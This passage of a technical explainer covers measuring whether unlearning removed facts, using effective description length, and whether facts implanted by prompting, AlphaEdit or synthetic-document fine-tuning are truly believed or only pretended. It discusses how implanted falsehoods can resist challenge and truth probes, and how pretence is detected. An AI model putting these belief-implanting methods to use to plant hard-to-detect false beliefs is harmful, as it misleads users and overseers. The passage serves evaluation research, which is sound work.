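The sum is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver who has only the questions and an identical copy of the model. The sender encodes the first label using the model's probabilities, the receiver decodes it, and both train their copies on it before continuing with the next. A label that the model predicts well takes few bits to send. The last term is the number of bits the final model would need for $n$ new labels. The difference is the number of bits in the message that went into improving the model's predictions.

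For example, suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2 to four successive labels, each before training on that label. The surprisals add up to $3+2+1+1=7$ bits. If the final model's average surprisal on new questions is 0.5 bits, EDL is $7-4\times0.5=5$ bits.

A few bits of EDL can accompany a large improvement. A single example may show the model which of its existing abilities a task calls for, and the model can use that information to improve its answers to thousands of questions. But a label's mutual information with the underlying rule can't exceed the label's own entropy, although Donoway and colleagues suggest it can. A two-way label, for example, conveys at most 1 bit on average.

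### Random labels and answer formats

If each label is decided by a coin toss, a model can't learn anything from the labels that helps with new questions. With 100 such labels and a model that gives both answers equal probability, the sum is 100 bits, the test loss is 1 bit per label, and EDL is 0. The model may have memorised all 100 labels, but EDL doesn't measure that. Repeating a measurement with shuffled labels is therefore a useful control.

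The result is zero only if the model's confidence is right for the task at both the start and end of training. Suppose memorising makes the model overconfident, and it gives one of the two answers a probability of 0.9 on new questions, regardless of which is right. Its test loss is then 1.74 bits, and EDL is −74 bits. If a model instead starts this overconfident and learns from the random labels to be cautious, EDL is positive even though the model has learned no answers. This could happen in a recovery test, because some unlearned models start confidently wrong.

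Learning an answer format also produces EDL. In the example of the invented countries, the reworded model gives the right town's bare name a surprisal of 4.47 bits, because it nearly always replies with a full sentence. Suppose a researcher trains it on bare names, and after ten examples the surprisal returns to the original 0.23 bits. EDL is then about $10\times(4.47-0.23)=42$ bits, although the model already named the right towns in its full sentences. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that carry the answer, or teaching the format beforehand. If the researcher counts both wordings of each answer, EDL falls to 0.

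### Recovery in the invented countries

Suppose a researcher trains each model on the capitals of 500 invented countries and tests it on the capitals of 500 others. The training can teach a model to give the town that its hidden state indicates, but one country's capital doesn't reveal another's. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a model's probabilities stay the same for the first ten examples. After that, any model that still has the facts goes back to naming the right town with probability 0.9.

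| Model | Right town before training | Right town after training, on new countries | EDL, counting both wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Rewording | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Suppression | 0.5 | 0.9 | 8.5 bits |
| Removal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reversal | 0.1 | 0.9 | 31.7 bits |

After suppression, each of the first ten labels has a surprisal of 1 bit and the final test loss is 0.15 bits, so EDL is $10\times(1-0.15)=8.5$ bits. After removal, every label has a surprisal of 1 bit and the final test loss is also 1 bit, so EDL is 0.

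EDL is small in both cases, so it doesn't show on its own whether the facts were there, but the improvement on countries left out of training does. Training that absorbed 8.5 bits reduced the suppressed model's total surprisal on those 500 countries by 424 bits, and it didn't improve the other model's answers. The original model also has an EDL of 0, in its case because it already gave the right answers, so the researcher has to report accuracy before and after training as well as EDL.

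Reteaching takes far more bits. Suppose the researcher trains the model that lost the facts on random draws from all 1,000 countries, and tests it on the same countries. Donoway and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which a task consists of $K$ separate concepts and the model must see each one to learn it. If learning a concept saves $\Delta$ bits on each later question about it, the expected EDL after $n$ examples is approximately

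$$K\Delta\left[1-\left(1+\frac nK\right)e^{-n/K}\right]$$

With 1,000 countries and a saving of 1 bit each, this is 264 bits after 1,000 examples and 960 after 5,000. It approaches 1,000 bits as the model learns every capital.

These figures depend on the training algorithm as well as the model. With a lower learning rate, the suppressed model might need 40 examples instead of ten to recover, and EDL would be 34 bits even if the final model was the same. Larger batches can also raise EDL. A researcher who trains on 100 examples at a time scores all 100 before the first update, so EDL is at least 85 bits however quickly the model could have recovered. Comparisons between models therefore need the same learning rate, batch size and stopping rule.

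The example also assumes that a single change suppressed all the countries. If the intervention had suppressed each country separately, training on half of them might leave the other half at 0.5, the same result as after removal.

### Whether results on skills carry over to single facts

Most experiments with EDL concern skills. *Bits That Count* (2026) used it to compare *elicitation*, in which training brings out an ability the model already has, with teaching a new one. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and in many cases a few bits from one example were enough to recover much of a model's best performance.

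Donoway and colleagues describe a direct test of this explanation. Teaching a model multiplication reduced the information it later needed for a related task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

A 2025 study, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, limited the number of parameters that training could change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 1,600 bits, so most of what the model needed must already have been in its other parameters. But a pretrained model may score badly partly because it doesn't answer in the required form, so some of the improvement may come from learning the format.

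A small amount of training can also fail to bring out a skill. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, training on 29 worked examples recovered substantial reasoning performance in a 32-billion-parameter model. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved little or got worse, even though their loss on held-out examples fell. EDL depends on the loss, so it could show a gain even when users would see no improvement.

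Practice on some multiplication problems can teach a model to solve others, so when a skill improves on new questions, the cause could be teaching or elicitation. The number of bits helps to distinguish them. But when facts are independent, as with countries' capitals, training on one can't teach another. Improvement on untrained countries is therefore already good evidence that the model had the facts, and EDL adds less.

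The thresholds for skills don't work for a single fact, because teaching one fact also takes very few bits. Choosing between two towns takes 1 bit, and choosing an address from 1,000 equally likely candidates takes about 10 bits. In the example above, restoring all the suppressed capitals took 8.5 bits. A low EDL therefore can't show that a particular address was in the model before the test. An average over many questions can't show it either, because a 1-bit gain on one fact in a test of 1,000 reduces the average surprisal by only 0.001 bits.

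To test whether unlearning removed one address, a researcher can train the model on other addresses that the same unlearning run targeted, leaving that one out. The researcher measures the surprisal of the right address, relative to plausible alternatives, before and after this training. Repeating the training several times, and doing the same with models that never saw the address, would show how much the surprisal changes by chance. If the right address becomes much more probable only in the unlearned model, the unlearning had not removed it. If it doesn't, the address may be gone, or the unlearning may have suppressed it in a way that training on other people's addresses does not undo.

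## Testing whether an implanted fact is believed

When a model gives the new answer after an intervention meant to correct a fact, there are at least three possible explanations. The model may believe the new fact, meaning that it relies on the fact wherever it matters. It may have learned only to repeat the new answer to one kind of question. Or it may give the answer that the prompt or the training seems to call for while still relying on the old fact elsewhere.

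Measurements on the trained question can't separate these explanations. In the example with the invented countries, the reversed model names the wrong town nine times out of ten. A believer, a repeater and a pretender could all do this with the same probabilities, and they would then have the same accuracy, the same surprisal and the same KL divergence from the original model. Other questions are more informative:

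| Explanation | Trained question | Question about a consequence | Trained question after a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model believes the new fact | New answer | New answer | Usually the new answer |
| It repeats a learned answer | New answer | Old answer | Either |
| It plays along | New answer | Often the new answer | Old answer |

The last column says "usually" because a believer can also change its mind when it meets a good argument.

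### Consistency with related statements

A model that believes a statement should also accept what follows from it. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues built a set of tests on this idea in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), later revised as *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models* (2023). They used small models of about 100 million parameters, fine-tuned to judge claims or answer questions.

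One pair of claims was "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain". When the models judged the first claim of such a pair correctly, they also judged the second correctly 85.6% of the time. Because all vertebrates have brains, a model that judges the second claim false should also judge the first false, but the models did so only 16.5% of the time. A model that judged every claim separately could produce both figures by being right about 85.6% of the second claims and calling 16.5% of the first claims false. Judging a consequence correctly is therefore weak evidence that a model connects the two claims, unless the model also passes the reverse test.

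An edit should also leave unrelated facts alone. For instance, changing which award a person received should not change the model's answer about where that person studied. The best of three updating methods left only 48% of the answers to such neighbouring questions unchanged, compared with 64% for randomly chosen questions. Hase and colleagues also changed a model's verdict on each of 10,444 claims in turn and recorded which other verdicts changed. For 5% of the claims, more than 390 other verdicts changed, and the connections looked essentially random. An edited model may therefore give the expected answer about a consequence only because the edit disturbed many answers, so a test of consequences also needs questions whose answers the edit should not affect.

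These scores count only changes in the chosen answer, as the researchers acknowledge. Probabilities allow a finer test, because if statement A implies statement B, then B must be at least as probable as A. A model that gives "true" a probability of 0.9 for the vertebrate claim and 0.6 for the brain claim is inconsistent, even though it answers "true" to both.

### Three ways to implant 24 false facts

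In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested much more than logical consistency. They define *belief depth* as how much an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. The model should use the fact in related tasks, maintain it under scrutiny, and represent it internally as it represents true statements. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and implanted one fact at a time.

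| Class of false fact | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Event before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 |
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Assad failed in December 2024 |

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. For each fact, the researchers used a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. The description settles many consequences that a one-sentence edit leaves open, such as whether the Earth's year changes length under a new law of gravity.

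They compared three methods:

- *System prompt.* Claude wrote 20 prompts for each fact, each meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- *AlphaEdit.* This method edits a matrix $W$ inside one layer, treating it as a store that links a vector $k$ for the subject of a sentence to a vector for the object. It looks for a change $\Delta$ that makes $(W+\Delta)k$ represent the new object while $\Delta K_0 \approx 0$, where the columns of $K_0$ are vectors computed from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Since $(W+\Delta)K_0 \approx WK_0$, other facts should stay as they were.
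- *Fine-tuning on synthetic documents.* A language model wrote 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that support the false fact. Llama then trained on these and on 40,000 ordinary web pages.

### Use in other tasks

One of the egregious false facts was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether a model used it, Slocum and colleagues asked the model for code to control a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Each answer depends on the baking temperature. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one.

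The paper plots the rates for each method and class of fact but doesn't give their values. Prompted and fine-tuned models generally used the implanted facts in all three kinds of test, though less so in practical tasks when the fact was egregious. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not use them. An edit often implanted one aspect of a fact without the rest, and adding more rewordings did not consistently help.

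The comparison somewhat disadvantages AlphaEdit, which links one short subject to one short object, so the researchers had to break each description into single sentences. Short sentences such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" lost their connection to the rest of the story, while longer ones blurred the vector that the method edits. The results show that AlphaEdit implants detailed stories poorly, but they are weaker evidence of how well it changes a single association.

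Another experiment shows why direct questions are not enough. The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts had produced them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the same description. More varied documents barely changed the model's answers to direct questions, but they greatly increased how often it used the fact in other tasks.

The pass rates depend on how the judge treats vague responses. In the test of practical tasks, the researchers instructed the judge to call a response ambiguous when in doubt, and they excluded ambiguous responses from the pass rate. In the test of consequences, a response that never mentioned the false fact generally counted as fitting the true one. Suppose that 15 of 100 responses use the false fact, 5 use the true one and 80 use neither. The first rule gives a pass rate of 75% (15 of 20) and the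 second gives 15% (15 of 100). Rates from the two tests are not comparable, although either test can still be used to compare methods.

A model might also pass tests of use because it brings up the implanted fact everywhere. Models fine-tuned on the synthetic documents alone sometimes mentioned the fact when answering questions that were only distantly related. Mixing in web pages reduced this, as did starting each document with a fixed tag that the model was not trained to predict, which taught the model to bring up the fact mainly after the tag. Even then, the models mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did. Tests of use should therefore include questions to which the fact is irrelevant.

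### Holding on to the fact under challenge

Slocum and colleagues challenged the models in three ways. They told a model that its training had just taught it something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the implanted fact. They also had Claude argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.

| Test | System prompt | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
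|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks | Mostly used, except egregious facts | Mostly not used | Mostly used, except egregious facts |
| Consequences and estimates | Mostly used | Mostly not used | Mostly used |
| Warning about false training | Large fall | Fact not held | Slight fall |
| Finding the error | Often rejected the fact | Fact not held | Held, except the least plausible facts |
| Four-turn debate | Often abandoned the fact | Fact not held | Mostly held |

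Kansas voters rejected the 2022 amendment, but after the warning the fine-tuned model still replied that it had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted and AlphaEdit models replied that it had failed. Even fine-tuning gave mixed results with egregiously false facts. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3 32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. In at most 10% of cases, the model switched between accepting and rejecting the implanted fact partway through. This may mean that the belief is deep, but the researchers also suggest that developers have not trained such models to question their existing beliefs.

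To check for pretence, the researchers told an unmodified model to pretend that each false fact was true. It did well on direct and multiple-choice questions, so those tests can't detect pretence. It did much worse when told to scrutinise its reasoning. In situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm, it also abandoned subtle false facts, and false events dated before the knowledge cutoff, more readily than the fine-tuned model did. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned model was not pretending in the same way, though a model that had learned to pretend more consistently might still pass.

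*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a researcher can't assume a fine-tuned model believes the inserted fact, because judging whether it does raises the same problems as judging any other belief, including role-play and dependence on context.

Evidence in the prompt was much more effective than argument. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the fine-tuned models often abandoned the implanted fact. But when the search returned the false account, the original model shifted toward it about as much for most classes of fact. Search results therefore seem to sway the models in general, so a model that abandons an implanted fact in response to them hasn't been shown to hold it shallowly.

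Genuine knowledge gives way too. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Misleading context reduced its accuracy on them from 100% to 33.8%. They then scored each fact by how well the model also answered questions about related facts:

$$S = \hat p_0 \times \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\hat p_i\Big)^{1/m}$$

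Here $\hat p_0$ is the share of correct answers to the main question, and $\hat p_1,\dots,\hat p_m$ are the shares for its $m$ neighbours. If the main question scores 1 and four neighbours score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, then $S$ is 0.52, so one poorly known neighbour lowers $S$ a lot. When other speakers in the prompt gave misleading information, accuracy fell by 17.6 points for the 35% of facts with the highest $S$ and by 28.8 points for the 35% with the lowest. Three other models showed similar gaps.

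The experiment supports the idea that a fact is more stable when the model also knows the facts around it, but it used true facts, so it doesn't replicate the work on implanted ones. It also suggests a better standard for challenge tests, which is to call an implanted fact shallow if the model abandons it under challenge more often than a true fact it knew equally well at the start.

A recovery test is harder to pass. A researcher could implant false versions of 100 independent facts, train the model to give the true answers to 50, and check whether the other 50 true answers return. Deeb and Roger used training on wrong answers as one of their unlearning methods, and most of the right answers came back. They trained on simple sentences, so varied documents might implant false facts more firmly. If the old answers return, that shows the model had kept them, but not that it was relying on them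 before the retraining.

### Two kinds of truth probe

Slocum and colleagues also examined hidden states. They trained a *standard truth probe* to separate true from false statements about the category of a described thing, such as company, artist or plant, and then applied it to the implanted facts. A fact passed only if the probe classified the implanted version as true and the original version as false.

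Both prompted and fine-tuned facts usually passed the probe test, except the egregious ones. But the model abandoned the prompted facts when challenged, so passing isn't enough to establish belief. The probe may detect what counts as true in the current conversation, which a system prompt can change without affecting what the model would say elsewhere. Consistent with this, adding the warning about false training lowered the probe's scores more for prompted facts than for fine-tuned ones.

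The *adversarial truth probe* is stricter because its training data includes implanted facts. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a linear probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. Including true implanted facts prevents the probe from succeeding just by recognising synthetic training material.

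This probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. Among the fine-tuned facts, it missed all the events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five before it. With only five events before the cutoff, the probe's true detection rate for such events could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

The result for events after the cutoff is also weaker evidence. The model had never learned what really happened, so its hidden states held no true version for the probe to find, and fine-tuning could add a fact without having to displace one. The three missed events before the cutoff are better evidence that an implanted fact can come to resemble genuine knowledge despite contrary training data.

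Slocum and colleagues caution that a model may not disbelieve the implanted facts that the probe did detect. It may represent them differently for another reason, such as the unusual words in the synthetic documents. When they broke the probe's direction down into simpler features, some concerned false statements and hypothetical situations, which would fit disbelief, but others responded to whether something was normal or conventional. Because the synthetic documents often described the implanted facts as surprising, the probe may have learned to detect surprise.

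This caution weakens the argument in the paper's introduction that the distinct internal representations of prompted facts are a sign that the model "knows" they are false. The collapse under challenge supports that conclusion much better than the probe does. To test whether the probe's direction represents disbelief, a researcher could shift the hidden states along it and see whether the model starts to reject the implanted fact.

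### Effects on neighbouring beliefs

An implanted fact should make some other statements more likely. If astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, for example, schools may have updated their science lessons in 2025. A small experiment on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters tested this for three false facts. It used a linear probe whose direction is the average hidden state for true statements minus the average for false ones. The table gives the probe's estimate of the probability that a statement is true, before and after fine-tuning on synthetic documents.

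| False fact and model size | Implanted fact | Statements it makes likelier | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking, 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| Cake baking, 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| New dwarf planet, 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| New dwarf planet, 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Arithmetic varies by place, 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
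| Arithmetic varies by place, 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

The implanted fact became more probable every time. In the smaller model, related statements always shifted to match it, but the model's judgments of unrelated statements changed too. In the larger model, the shift in related statements was clear only for the claim about arithmetic.

The small shifts in the table mean little. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but here the sums range from 0.80 to 1.25. In the larger model, the dwarf planet statement and its negation both became less probable, which can't be a coherent change of belief.

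Training on false facts also narrowed the gap between the probe's scores for plainly true and plainly false statements. In the original 8-billion-parameter model, the probe gave true statements an average probability 0.88 higher than false ones. After training on the false facts, the gap was 0.78, 0.73 and 0.67. Training on two sets of ordinary dialogues left it at 0.88 and 0.89, but training on mathematical solutions reduced it to 0.75, more than the false baking advice did, so falsehood may not be the only cause. A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean more errors. If every true statement scored 0.70 and every false one 0.03, the gap would be only 0.67, but the probe would still separate them perfectly.

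The gap shrank even with a probe refitted after the training, so a shift in the probe's direction doesn't fully explain it. This seriously complicates before-and-after comparisons. A probe fitted to the original model may give an implanted fact a middling score because the changed model represents the fact as neither clearly true nor clearly false, or because the probe now gives every statement a less extreme score. Researchers can check by applying both the old probe and a newly fitted one to ordinary true and false statements in the changed model.

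### Pass rates as log-odds and bits

Facts that start at different pass rates are easier to compare in log-odds, $\log_2\frac{r}{1-r}$ for a pass rate $r$, than in percentages. If a challenge reduces one fact's pass rate from 99% to 90% and another's from 60% to 12%, both facts lose about 3.5 bits. The challenge was equally strong in both cases, and the first fact looks more robust in percentages only because it started higher.

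The same applies to implanting a fact. In the table above, the dwarf planet's rise from 0.94 to 0.99 in the smaller model is about 2.7 bits of log-odds, more than the 1.9 bits for the arithmetic claim's rise from 0.68 to 0.89. Log-odds also let us measure how far training moved a belief separately from where the belief started. Adding 5 bits would raise a belief from 20% to 89%, but would raise one that starts at 0.1% to only 3%. Slocum and colleagues found that the log-probability the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions predicted how well fine-tuning would implant the fact, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most of their tests.

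Log-odds become infinite at 0% and 100%, and they exaggerate small errors near those limits. Adding half a pass and half a failure to the counts avoids infinite values, but the maximum then depends on the number of questions, since 20 passes out of 20 give 5.4 bits and 40 out of 40 give 6.3 bits. For multiple-choice tests, the model's own probabilities are a better starting point than the share of questions it passed.

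Bits can also express how much a test reveals. The evidence that one pass provides for belief over pretence is

$$\log_2\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{belief})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{pretence})}$$

Genuine facts can be used to estimate the pass rate for believed facts, and a model told to pretend can be used to estimate the rate for facts that aren't believed. Suppose, for illustration, that genuine facts pass a direct question 95% of the time and pretended ones 90%. Passing then gives 0.08 bits of evidence for belief. If genuine facts survive a challenge 90% of the time and pretended ones 30%, surviving gives 1.6 bits, about twenty times as much as passing a direct question. Failing the challenge gives 2.8 bits of evidence against belief.

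We can add the bits of evidence from several tests only if the results are independent once we know whether the model believes the fact or is pretending. Forty questions about cake baking are not independent, because a model that gives in to one challenge will probably give in to similar ones. Adding their scores would count the same evidence forty times. The number of separate facts therefore limits the strength of the conclusion more than the number of questions does. The calculation also covers only the kind of pretence that the researchers tested.
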